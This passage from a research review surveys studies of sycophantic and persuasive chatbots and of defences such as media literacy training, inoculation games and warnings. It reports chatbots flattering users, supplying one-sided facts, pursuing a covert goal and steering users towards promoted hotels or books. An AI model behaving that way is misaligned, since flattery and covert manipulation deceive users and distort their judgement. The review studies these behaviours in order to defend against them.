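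Participants viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which fits the hostile media effect. They also preferred the sycophantic chatbots, and talking to them raised participants' opinions of their own intelligence and empathy. In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated flattery from information by having some chatbots give facts and others only agree or disagree. One-sided facts accounted for the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for enjoyment. A user who asks the chatbot to drop the compliments they notice may therefore still get the one-sided facts that change their opinion.

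*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains mathematically how examples that are all correct can produce false certainty. Suppose, in a simplified case, that a person is trying to find the rule behind some sequences of numbers and thinks a narrow rule and a broad one equally likely. Under the narrow rule, every sequence would look the way they expect. Under the broad rule, only half would. If the sequences are a fair sample, each one that fits their expectation doubles the odds in favour of the narrow rule. After three, the odds are

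1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1

and the person should be about 89 percent sure. But if a chatbot picks the examples to suit the person's guess, it will show fitting examples whichever rule is true, and they are worth nothing as evidence. The person's reasoning is sound, and their mistake is to think that the sample is fair.

The paper's experiment gave 557 people a task of this kind, in which the true rule allowed any even numbers. Of the people who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 percent discovered the rule, nearly five times the share among people who used an unmodified chatbot. The unmodified chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. This result is stronger in one respect than a change in political attitudes, because the task has a right answer and most people were plainly mistaken to become more certain. But people care less about number sequences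 than about gun control, and someone curious about a rule can ask for a counterexample.

### Being right in an argument

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied flattery in personal conflicts, in the work that also found people trusting flattering chatbots more. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved of the writer's behaviour or criticised it. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The model had instructions to treat what they had done as either justified or unjustified. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.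 The table gives the difference that approval made on scales from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with friendly or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a human or an AI as the supposed author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

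Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote to the other person. After criticism, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent after approval.

These differences don't measure the effect of flattery alone. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval, so some of each difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so a person who felt more in the right after talking to the flattering chatbot may have been wrong, or may have been someone who apologises too readily.

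Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people who had talked to the critical chatbot mentioned objectivity about as often, so you couldn't tell from this praise whether a chatbot had flattered someone. The critical chatbot was also one-sided, so neither deserved the praise. Rathje's participants, by contrast, saw bias in the chatbots that disagreed with them. Perhaps people suspect bias more readily in politics, or perhaps the survey question prompted them to think of it.

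In the experiment that varied the supposed author, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. People trusted the advice less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies, one lasting three weeks, with 3,075 people. They compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The sycophantic AI gave people emotional support straight away but made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding over time. Someone who finds a friend tiresome after three weeks of using such an AI can easily blame the friend and has little reason to suspect the chatbot.

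Some evidence also suggests that people don't take everything a flattering chatbot says at face value. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared people who leaned towards opposite choices before they talked to a chatbot that the researchers had measured as sycophantic. After the conversation, the two groups' guesses about other people's choices moved slightly closer together, by 0.11 standard deviations. The guesses should have moved apart if each group had taken the chatbot's agreement as a sign that most people would choose as they did.

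### Users who notice flattery

Some users spot sycophancy without a researcher's help. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments collected from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users had noticed the praise at the start of replies. Others had tested the chatbot by proposing bad business ideas, pretending to be a different person, or asking another model the same question.

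Pretending to be someone else is the cleverest of these tests because it changes who seems to be asking while keeping the question the same. If the answer switches sides to match the user's pretended view, the user has evidence that it depends on who is asking, which no single reply could reveal. Researchers make a similar comparison on a larger scale, between groups.

Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for 73 words related to sycophancy, so they can't tell how many ordinary users notice it. Noticing that a chatbot flatters is also different from noticing that the flattery has worked. Only about 0.26 percent of users worried that it might inflate people's sense of their own importance, and the one quoted on this was talking about other people whom ChatGPT had convinced they were geniuses. A user with health anxiety described an effect on themselves, writing that ChatGPT supplied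 figures about illnesses whenever they asked and left them stuck in the same spiral of worry.

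## Media literacy training and inoculation

A few Reddit users worked out on their own how to test ChatGPT for flattery. Media literacy training tries to teach habits like this to people who wouldn't think of them, and researchers have tested the training on tens of thousands of volunteers. Almost all of these tests used news headlines and social media posts, so they are good evidence on whether training helps people judge those, but much weaker evidence on whether it would help them with a chatbot.

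### Tips and lateral reading

The simplest training is a list of tips. In 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues tested Facebook's tips for spotting false news, which included distrusting sensational headlines, looking closely at the web address, checking the date, and seeing whether other outlets had reported the same story. They showed the tips to a random share of 4,907 American and about 7,000 Indian participants and asked everyone to rate the accuracy of headlines. The tips widened the gap between ratings of mainstream and false headlines by 26.5 percent in the United States and by 17.5 percent among well-educated Indians who took the survey online. They had no effect in a largely rural area of northern India, where far fewer people used social media. Several weeks later, the researchers could still measure the gain among Americans but not among Indians.

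People who read the tips became somewhat better at telling true headlines from false ones. Their trust in true headlines fell a little, but their trust in false headlines fell further.

Many such tips tell people to look harder at the page. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford think this is often a mistake. They watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. In one task, participants compared the sites of two US organisations for children's doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body, and the American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away over the Academy's support for adoption by same-sex couples. The historians and students mostly stayed on the two sites and considered their layout, references and official-sounding names. Many historians thought both sites were reliable,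 and most students preferred the College's. The fact-checkers hardly read the pages before opening new tabs to search for what others had written about the two organisations, and all of them judged the Academy more reliable.

Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. It works because a site's owner controls how the site looks but not what others write about it. In a later study in one urban district, 271 high school students took six 50-minute lessons in lateral reading and improved more at judging online sources than 228 students in ordinary classes. The researchers matched the two groups instead of assigning students at random, so some of the difference may be due to the teachers.

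### Inoculation against arguments and techniques

Inoculation research began in the early 1960s, when the psychologist William McGuire studied truisms that nobody disputes, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He suspected that people would defend such beliefs badly because they had never had to, much as a body has no defence against a germ it has never been exposed to. Some students read weak arguments against a truism along with replies to them, and others read only arguments in its favour. When McGuire later presented stronger arguments against the truism, the first group held on to it better. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found that this protection extends to counterarguments that the inoculation didn't mention.

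McGuire measured how well people resisted persuasion, but not whether they could tell true claims from false ones. His method would presumably help people defend a mistaken belief just as well, so it is useful only if the teacher has picked a belief worth keeping.

Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden of Cambridge adapted the idea to misinformation by teaching people manipulation techniques instead of replies to particular arguments. This approach is also called prebunking because, unlike debunking, it comes before the false claim. In their online game *Bad News*, the player produces fake news and tries to attract followers without losing all credibility. The game takes about 15 minutes and covers six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarising groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. A shorter game, *Go Viral!*, covers fearmongering,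 fake experts and conspiracy theories about COVID-19 in about five minutes. More recent versions are short videos. One on false dilemmas uses the *Star Wars* scene in which Anakin Skywalker tells his old teacher that anyone who isn't with him is his enemy.

### Better judgement or more distrust

Early studies of the games reported that players trusted false posts less after playing. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, pointed out that some of these studies also collected ratings of true posts but left them out of the main analysis or didn't report them. Without those ratings, nobody could tell whether players had become better judges or just more suspicious, so the two researchers reanalysed the data from five papers using signal detection theory.

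Players had rated posts on a seven-point scale, so the researchers could treat each point in turn as the threshold for calling a post true. This gives a series of hit and false-alarm rates, which form a curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a person rates a random true post above a random false one, and 0.5 means that they are guessing. A separate index of distrust runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when people lean towards calling posts false. These are the averages before and after the game in the four experiments with a control group that included both measures for players and non-players:

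| Experiment | Area under the curve, players | Area under the curve, control group | Distrust, players | Distrust, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 198 people | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.07 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, 118 people | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.86 | −0.16 → 0.14 | −0.21 → −0.14 |
| *Bad News*, 110 people | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.05 → 0.20 | −0.01 → 0.03 |
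| *Go Viral!*, 386 people | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.05 → 0.21 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

Distrust rose by 0.11 to 0.23 more among players than in the control group, while discrimination rose by only 0.01 to 0.03 more. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games make people more distrustful without improving their judgement. The evidence for added distrust is strong. The table shows that any gain in discrimination is small, but experiments of this size could easily miss a small gain, and all four differences favour the games.

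The largest dataset does show a gain. Among 13,564 people who answered questions before and after playing *Bad News* online, the area under the curve rose from 0.88 to 0.91, which means they ranked a false post above a true one in about 9 of 100 pairs, down from 12. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham call this effect almost negligible. Stronger reasons for caution are that there was no control group and that players rated the same five posts twice. The researchers had also written the three false posts to match techniques from the game, while the two true ones came from real news.

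*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports a new experiment that also found more distrust and little or no improvement in discrimination. The paper raises the possibility that the game changes how people use the rating scale rather than what they believe. After playing, someone might rate a post 3 instead of 4 but find it just as plausible as before.

The developers of the games and their colleagues replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more distrustful in general. Stafford finds the analysis rigorous and notes that the researchers registered their plans in advance and shared their data and code. His one hesitation is that all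 the experiments come from the same research group. If they share a flaw, such as posts that are too obviously false, adding more experiments won't remove it.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint using different data, comes to the opposite conclusion. It pools 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and compares inoculation with other methods. The main results are each method's effects on people's d′ and criterion, compared with no training. A positive change in criterion means people called more items false.

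| Method | People | Change in d′ (range of uncertainty) | Change in criterion (range of uncertainty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 729 | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.14) | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.21) |
| Media literacy | 5,015 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| Writing advice to older relatives | 1,458 | 0.05 (−0.09 to 0.20) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) |
| Reminders to think about accuracy | 1,150 | 0.04 (−0.10 to 0.20) | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.09) |
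| Payment for correct answers | 1,246 | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |

Only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis received inoculation, so this is a much smaller test of inoculation than the total of 30,530 suggests. The range for the change in their d′ reaches 0.14, which would raise a person's chance of ranking a true post above a false one from 75 to about 78 percent. That is about as large as the best result in the table of game experiments, so the preprint can't rule out a gain as large as the games might plausibly produce. Its result for media literacy is also less negative than the abstract suggests, since the range only just includes zero.

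The way the researchers prepared the data may also have affected the results. They converted ratings into judgements of true or false. On scales with a midpoint, such as the seven-point scale in the game studies, they treated midpoint answers as missing and excluded participants with missing answers. According to the supplement to *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, this and similar losses removed 27.7 percent of participants. People choose the midpoint when they aren't sure, so the exclusions may have removed the people a lesson might help.

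Sample size may therefore partly explain the disagreement about discrimination, since a gain too small to detect in 100 or 729 people can become clear in 37,025. The disagreement about distrust is harder to explain, because Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also used the Cambridge group's data and found that the games clearly increased distrust.

The choice of posts may be part of the explanation. In another *Bad News* experiment that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, players who rated one set of posts became much more distrustful (from 0.21 to 0.36 on the index), while players who rated a different set hardly changed (from 0.14 to 0.17). A meta-analysis could therefore show more distrust or none, depending on which posts its experiments used.

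An analysis by researchers from neither camp would help. Pfänder and Altay (2025) describe one in progress in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, but the 13 experiments they had collected by June 2025 included none of the inoculation games.

### Manipulative posts and false ones

The two sides also differ somewhat on what people should be able to detect. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) counts a headline as misinformation if it is false or otherwise misleading. Its example is a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was accurate, but it suggested that the vaccine had killed him, and there was no evidence of that at the time. Rejecting it would count as correct on a test of spotting manipulation but as an error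 on a test of telling true headlines from false ones.

Inoculation teaches people to recognise techniques, which helps them judge truth only if false posts use those techniques more often than true ones do. Suppose a game teaches people to reject any post that plays on their emotions. In a test where 80 percent of the false posts and 10 percent of the true ones do this, the rule gives a d′ of about 2.1. In a news feed where the figures are 60 and 40 percent, the same rule gives a d′ of only about 0.5. Researchers who write their own false posts to illustrate a technique, and pair them with calm true ones, are likely to create a test like the first.

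In 2024, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported five studies of inoculation with 7,286 participants. They took true and false claims from real news and varied whether each headline was emotionally manipulative, independently of whether the claim was true. An inoculation against emotional manipulation made people better at identifying it, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Adding a prompt that drew attention to accuracy did make people better at judging truth, because they believed more of the true headlines.

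The best explanation of the conflict so far is probably that people learn what the games and videos teach, but whether this makes them better judges of truth depends on how well the technique separates true from false in the posts they see. The accuracy prompt may have helped because it reminded people that a true story can also be upsetting.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, trained people to recognise persuasion strategies and tested the training on false claims written by AI. They first used a language model to look for these strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65 percent of the claims. They then taught the strategies to some of 749 American adults, who practised identifying them in three claims. Some of those trained also read that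 a persuasive technique doesn't by itself make a claim false. All 749 adults rated how believable they found 20 claims on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o had written the 13 false ones.

Compared with no lesson, the lesson with the reminder widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by an average of 0.23 points, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.39). It widened the gap by 0.42 points (range 0.03 to 0.80) on claims about unfamiliar topics, but by only 0.04 points on familiar ones. Average belief in true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in all five groups, so the lesson didn't make people more distrustful.

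The gain on unfamiliar topics is the more interesting result for chatbot users, who mostly ask about things they don't know. Guo and colleagues planned this comparison in advance, but the range nearly reaches zero, and the finding needs repeating. When explaining their ratings of false claims, people who had taken the lesson named one of the strategies in only 4.1 percent of explanations, compared with 1.3 percent for people without a lesson. The researchers drew their list of strategies from fact-checked claims, so they can't tell from it how often ordinary true claims use the same strategies, as when a doctor who recommends a vaccine appeals to authority.

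Guo and colleagues ran the same test on language models, which rated claims while role-playing as American survey respondents. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, became worse at telling true claims from false ones when given the list of strategies without the reminder. Its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its ratings of false claims didn't fall. Critics of the games worry that people will make the same error, but the people in this experiment didn't.

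### Distrust of true news

People are more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news, so a general increase in distrust would add to their more common mistake, even though it might also lead them to believe fewer lies. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 papers with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as far more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations.

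In 2024, Emma Hoes and colleagues tested three standard remedies for misinformation: fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. In three experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, all three remedies made people believe false claims less, but also made them believe true claims less. Stafford counts this among the evidence against inoculation, but it's better evidence about tips and fact-checks, since none of the remedies teaches manipulation techniques through weakened examples.

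Some training avoids the problem. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, people who had learned to think about accuracy became slightly better at recognising false statements against climate action, by 0.11 standard deviations. Their judgements of true statements, including ones that people might use to argue for delay, stayed about the same. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculation made true information more credible. But that result seems to conflict with the game studies, where players rated everything as less reliable, and an average across such different kinds of training may not describe any of them well.

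The preprint's result for payment suggests that lack of skill is only part of the problem. Payment improved discrimination more than any kind of training whose effect was measured with reasonable precision, and it didn't increase distrust. Payment doesn't teach anyone to spot false news, so the participants must already have known how to do better but not made the effort. Paying the public to read carefully isn't practical, but unused skill may also be why a reminder about accuracy helped in Pennycook's studies when the lesson alone did not.

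### How long the effect lasts

The effect of inoculation fades over time. In five experiments with 11,759 people, published in 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that text and video inoculations could remain effective for a month, while the effect of games seemed to fade faster. The researchers attribute much of the decline to forgetting, because people who remembered the lesson better also resisted misinformation better. Booster sessions that refreshed people's memory made the effect last longer, so a schools programme or an advertising campaign would have to repeat its lessons.

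The preprint's follow-up results fit this. By four weeks after the lesson, people who had received inoculation had lost 0.22 in d′ relative to untrained people. Untrained people's d′ rose by 0.15 after three weeks and 0.18 after four, perhaps because they had practised on the first test or because the later headlines were easier. This is the improvement in discrimination that the abstract reports after three to four weeks, which could be mistaken for a delayed benefit of training.

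If a lesson mostly makes people distrustful, boosters that refresh their memory of it may keep them distrustful for longer. Follow-up studies, like the first tests, therefore need to include true items.

### From quizzes to behaviour

People in experiments judge headlines because a researcher has asked them to, but on social media they are looking for something else, and any lesson has to compete with other content for their attention. Roozenbeek and colleagues tested inoculation under these conditions in 2022 by showing videos as advertisements on YouTube. Some users answered a quiz question within a day, and those who had seen a video recognised the manipulation technique about 5 to 10 percent more often than those who hadn't.

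A later test on Instagram found a much larger effect. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, showed a 19-second video advertisement to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. The video warned about emotional manipulation, using the made-up headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as an example. Between one and ten days later, some users saw another invented headline and chose whether it was an example of fearmongering or a false dilemma. Of those who had watched the video, 59.6 percent correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2 percent of a control group. The gap persisted five months later, when the figures were 66.4 and 44.0 percent.

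The question offered only two answers, both names of manipulation techniques. Participants couldn't answer that the headline was harmless, and none of them saw a harmless one, so the quiz can't measure whether they could tell manipulative headlines from harmless ones. A viewer who remembered only that the advertisement was about fear would have answered correctly. The control group scored 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, probably because "false dilemma" sounded like the right term for a dubious headline. The viewers' 59.6 percent is less impressive compared with guessing than with the control group's score.

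The comparison wasn't properly randomised either. Instagram doesn't let advertisers assign people at random, so the researchers put users born in April, July or October in the control group, which is a sensible substitute. But they limited the treated group to people who had watched at least half the video, about 12 percent of those it reached. Someone who watches half an advertisement about manipulation may be more interested in the subject than the average user. Fewer than one in 100 people in either group answered the quiz, which leaves even more room for differences between the groups.

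These problems make the five-month result less reassuring than it looks. If the video taught people something, we would expect them to forget some of it, as in Maertens' experiments. If the people who watched it were already better at such quizzes, the gap would stay the same over time. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a lesson about a single technique is easier to remember, which is also possible. They acknowledge the selection problem and say the follow-up probably reached different individuals. Google's Jigsaw unit, which runs prebunking campaigns, paid for the study.

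People who have learned to recognise a technique may still behave as before. Lu and colleagues found that inoculation made misinformation less credible to people but had no significant effect on their willingness to share it (p = 0.12). On Instagram, 0.31 percent of people who viewed the video clicked a link to learn more, about three times the control group's 0.11 percent.

The best evidence on everyday behaviour comes from studies of phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords. Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. In 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues reported an eight-month experiment at a large American healthcare organisation, with ten simulated attacks on more than 19,500 employees. They randomly assigned employees to different kinds of lesson or to none. The employees were at work, didn't know which emails were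 tests, and had good reason not to click.

Training reduced the share of employees who fell for a phishing email by only about 1.7 percentage points. The subject of the email mattered far more. Under 2 percent clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while more than 30 percent clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. Employees who had recently completed the mandatory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

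One reason is that people hardly looked at the lessons. In about three quarters of cases, they spent a minute or less on the page, and many closed it immediately. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to fall for later emails, but they may have been more careful to begin with. This is a fair test of what an organisation can expect when it gives brief lessons to busy people, but not of what an attentive person could learn from a good course. A chatbot company that showed its users a page of tips would probably have the same problem with inattention.

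### Using the same skills with a chatbot

Most of what these courses teach depends on features that a chatbot's answer lacks, such as a headline, a web address and a date. Lateral reading works best when a page has an owner with a reputation, but looking up the company behind a chatbot won't reveal the chatbot's hidden instructions. Users can still look up the facts in an answer or open the sources it cites, which is a good way to catch errors but not omissions.

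Another weakness of teaching people lists of techniques is that AI can influence them without using the listed ones. The model with a covert goal in the Google DeepMind study seldom used recognisable manipulative cues, and the chatbot that sold e-books described some books warmly and others flatly. Someone could get a perfect score in *Bad News* and still see nothing wrong with those descriptions. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) notes that prebunking has to anticipate the tactics people will meet and often fails to generalise across subjects. Both limits matter with chatbots, which can discuss any subject and change their approach to suit each user.

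People also lose more by rejecting a chatbot's answer than by rejecting a headline. Someone who wrongly dismisses a story about yoga loses very little, but dismissing a diet plan because it mentions a sponsored app means losing the whole plan, most of which may be sound. Chatbot users need to separate the slanted sentence from the useful ones around it, and none of the tests described here required that. The AI-written claims in Guo and colleagues' experiment come closest, but they appeared without a preceding conversation or any useful help alongside them.

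McGuire's original method may protect people against slanted answers better than its modern successors do, because it teaches the arguments themselves, including ones a chatbot might leave out. But someone has to supply those arguments before the conversation, for whatever subject the user will ask about.

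## Warnings and short lessons about AI persuasion

McGuire's method supplies people with arguments, whereas a warning only tells them that someone is about to try to change their minds, so they have to think of the objections themselves. Psychologists call this forewarning and have studied it since the early 1960s. A warning takes seconds to read and can be used for any subject, so it would be a very easy defence to use against persuasive chatbots if it worked. Warnings have worked quite well in some experiments and had no effect in others.

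### What people do with a warning

In 1977, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo warned people what an expert was going to argue and had them write down their thoughts before the message arrived. People thought of arguments against the expert and in favour of what they already believed. Afterwards, they disagreed with the expert's position more than people who had received neither the warning nor the message.

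*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled 17 studies that compared people who got a warning before a persuasive message with people who got only the message. The warning reduced persuasion by 0.38 standard deviations, which means that about 65 percent of people without a warning moved more than the average person with one. But in the seven studies that allowed the comparison, people who got the warning and the message still ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than people who got neither.

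The average hides large differences between conditions:

| Condition | Effect of the warning (negative means less persuasion) |
|---|---|
| All 17 studies | −0.38 |
| Topics that would soon affect the listener | −0.92 |
| Topics that would not | −0.01 |
| Listener wrote down thoughts after the warning | −0.64 |
| Listener did an unrelated task after the warning | +0.20 (not significant) |

The two rows about topics come from six experiments. In most of them, students heard about a new university policy, such as a final examination in every subject, that would start either immediately or years later. The warning helped a great deal when the students would have to sit the examination, but not at all when they wouldn't. The last two rows suggest that this is because a warning helps only if people think up objections, which they don't do when the topic hardly concerns them or something else has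 their attention.

Time between the warning and the message also helps people resist, but only if they are motivated to use it. Across all the studies, a delay made no reliable difference. In three studies on topics that mattered to the listeners, such as higher bus fares, a delay of two to ten minutes increased resistance by a further 0.34 standard deviations. One of the three, Hass and Grady's 1975 experiment *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, found that a warning about the speaker's intention to persuade worked immediately, while a warning about the speaker's topic and position worked only after a delay. Hass and Grady thought that two different mechanisms might be involved. People may resist pressure itself without thinking about the subject, but they need time to prepare objections.

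Wood and Quinn found that warnings that mention an intention to persuade worked about as well as warnings that gave only the topic and position (−0.45 and −0.42). If dislike of pressure were the main reason warnings work, those that mention the intention should work best overall. Wood and Quinn favour the explanation based on objections, though they admit that few of the studies measured people's motives directly.

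Wood and Quinn also looked at 20 studies that measured opinions after the warning but before any message. People had already moved towards the speaker's side, by 0.37 standard deviations on average and by 0.71 when the speaker was an expert. The shift disappeared if the experimenters then cancelled the message. Wood and Quinn suggest that people who expect to lose an argument would rather agree in advance than feel gullible later. The early shift happened mainly on topics people cared little about, and it didn't make the message more persuasive once it arrived.

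Like McGuire's inoculation, a warning helps people defend whatever they already believe, so the theory gives no particular reason to expect better judgement.

### A warning before a political argument

Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested warnings on 3,208 Americans in two experiments, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used facts with some and emotional appeals with others. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 issues, including the minimum wage and the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against the view the person had just stated. For people near the middle of the scale, the researchers assigned the chatbot a side at random.

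Some participants first read a short paragraph explaining that LLMs make honest mistakes but can also have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, another group read the same paragraph and then learned which way the researchers had told the chatbot to push.

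In the housing experiment, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale (range 0.74 to 2.89). In the second experiment, the general warning reduced it by 3.23 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), and the warning that named the direction of persuasion reduced it by 3.50 (p = 0.046). The difference between those two warnings was negligible (p = 0.86), perhaps because anyone who had just supported a higher minimum wage and then read a reply attacking it could already tell which side the chatbot was arguing for. But each of the two estimates could be off by more than three points, so the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from naming the direction.

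Pooling everything, Orchinik and Rand conclude that warnings cut persuasion by 48.1 percent, with a range of 36.8 to 59.5.

The researchers also pooled the results in points and found that warnings reduced the shift by 2.06 points (range 0.73 to 3.40). That is only about 24 percent of the average 8.42-point shift among people who weren't warned. Both calculations are correct, but they average the data differently. For the percentage, the researchers made 32 comparisons, one for each combination of warning and topic or style of argument. They divided the reduction in each comparison by the shift among unwarned people in that same comparison, then averaged the results. The 2.06 and 8.42 are also averages, but each weights the comparisons differently, so dividing one by the other can give a different percentage.

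An invented example shows how far apart the answers can get. Suppose a warning halves the shift in two experiments, from 4 points to 2 in a large one and from 12 points to 6 in a small one. Pooling gives more weight to precise results, so the large experiment might get nine tenths of the weight in the average reduction:

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 points

When results disagree widely, though, the usual method weights them more evenly. Shifts of 4 and 12 points disagree a lot, so their average might be 8. The reduction is then 30 percent of the average shift, even though the warning removed half of the shift in both experiments. Something similar probably happened here. The average shift of 8.42 has a range of 0.50 to 16.34, which suggests very uneven shifts, while the pooled reduction of 2.06 is close to the 1.81 from the larger housing experiment. "About half" is a fair description of the warning's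 relative effect, but that effect amounted to two or three points on a 100-point scale.

The share could be an underestimate. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even without a chatbot, and here the chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle. Part of the 8.42 points may be this ordinary drift, which no warning can prevent. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that the shifts don't measure persuasion alone, although the comparison between people with and without a warning is sound.

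General trust in AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100 among people who saw a warning, compared with those who didn't, and the range includes zero (−2.35 to 0.69). The researchers take this as a sign that the warning protects people against political persuasion in particular. This evidence is hopeful but indirect, because every chatbot in the two experiments was instructed to argue for one side. The experiments therefore couldn't test whether people who saw a warning would still listen to a balanced chatbot. The paper is a September 2026 preprint that hasn't yet been peer-reviewed.

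### The price of resistance

People who resist a chatbot may also be resisting a correction, as in an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison. Their strongest warning about bias against people's own party cut persuasion by 28 percent. A milder version that didn't mention the head of OpenAI cut it by 23 percent (range 9 to 35).

The messages also had effects beyond the conversation. Among people who saw the strongest one, general trust in AI chatbots fell by 0.10 standard deviations, and support for politicians who use AI to gather information on policy fell by 0.24. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that people who claimed to know the subject reacted differently from those who didn't, although one might hope that informed people would use the warning more selectively.

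Whether a blunt warning does more good than harm depends on what people are likely to meet. Suppose it reduces a chatbot's influence by the same fraction r whatever the chatbot is arguing. Let p be the share of conversations that mislead, and let each of these do h times as much harm as a sound conversation does good. The warning prevents harm of r × p × h and costs r × (1 − p) in lost benefit, so it is worth having when

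p > 1 / (1 + h)

If a misleading conversation does as much harm as a sound one does good, more than half of all conversations would have to be misleading for a warning to do more good than harm. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold falls to one in five. The strength of the warning, r, changes the size of the net benefit or harm but not the threshold. On these assumptions, warnings make more sense for a campaign's chatbot than for a general assistant that people mostly ask about recipes and spreadsheets. A warning that helped people tell misleading conversations from sound ones would avoid this trade-off, but neither of these studies shows that its warnings did.

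### Playing the part of a language model

A lesson has more room than a warning to explain why a chatbot might mislead. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a game of about 15 minutes called LLMimic, in which the player acts as a language model in training. The player first predicts the next word of a text, which is how a model learns from large amounts of writing, and then answers questions by imitating sample answers. In the last stage, the player chooses between two acceptable replies and earns a reward for picking the one that scores higher. The player also writes persuasive messages about losing weight and sees how models use emotional appeals and personal details.

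Fan and colleagues had 274 Americans either play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each then talked to one of three chatbots built on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money from people without a particular cause, and the third helped them choose among five hotels, some of which it presented as "Featured". The researchers counted people as persuaded if they paid or picked the promoted hotel. Nobody paid real money, but the researchers told participants to behave as if they would.

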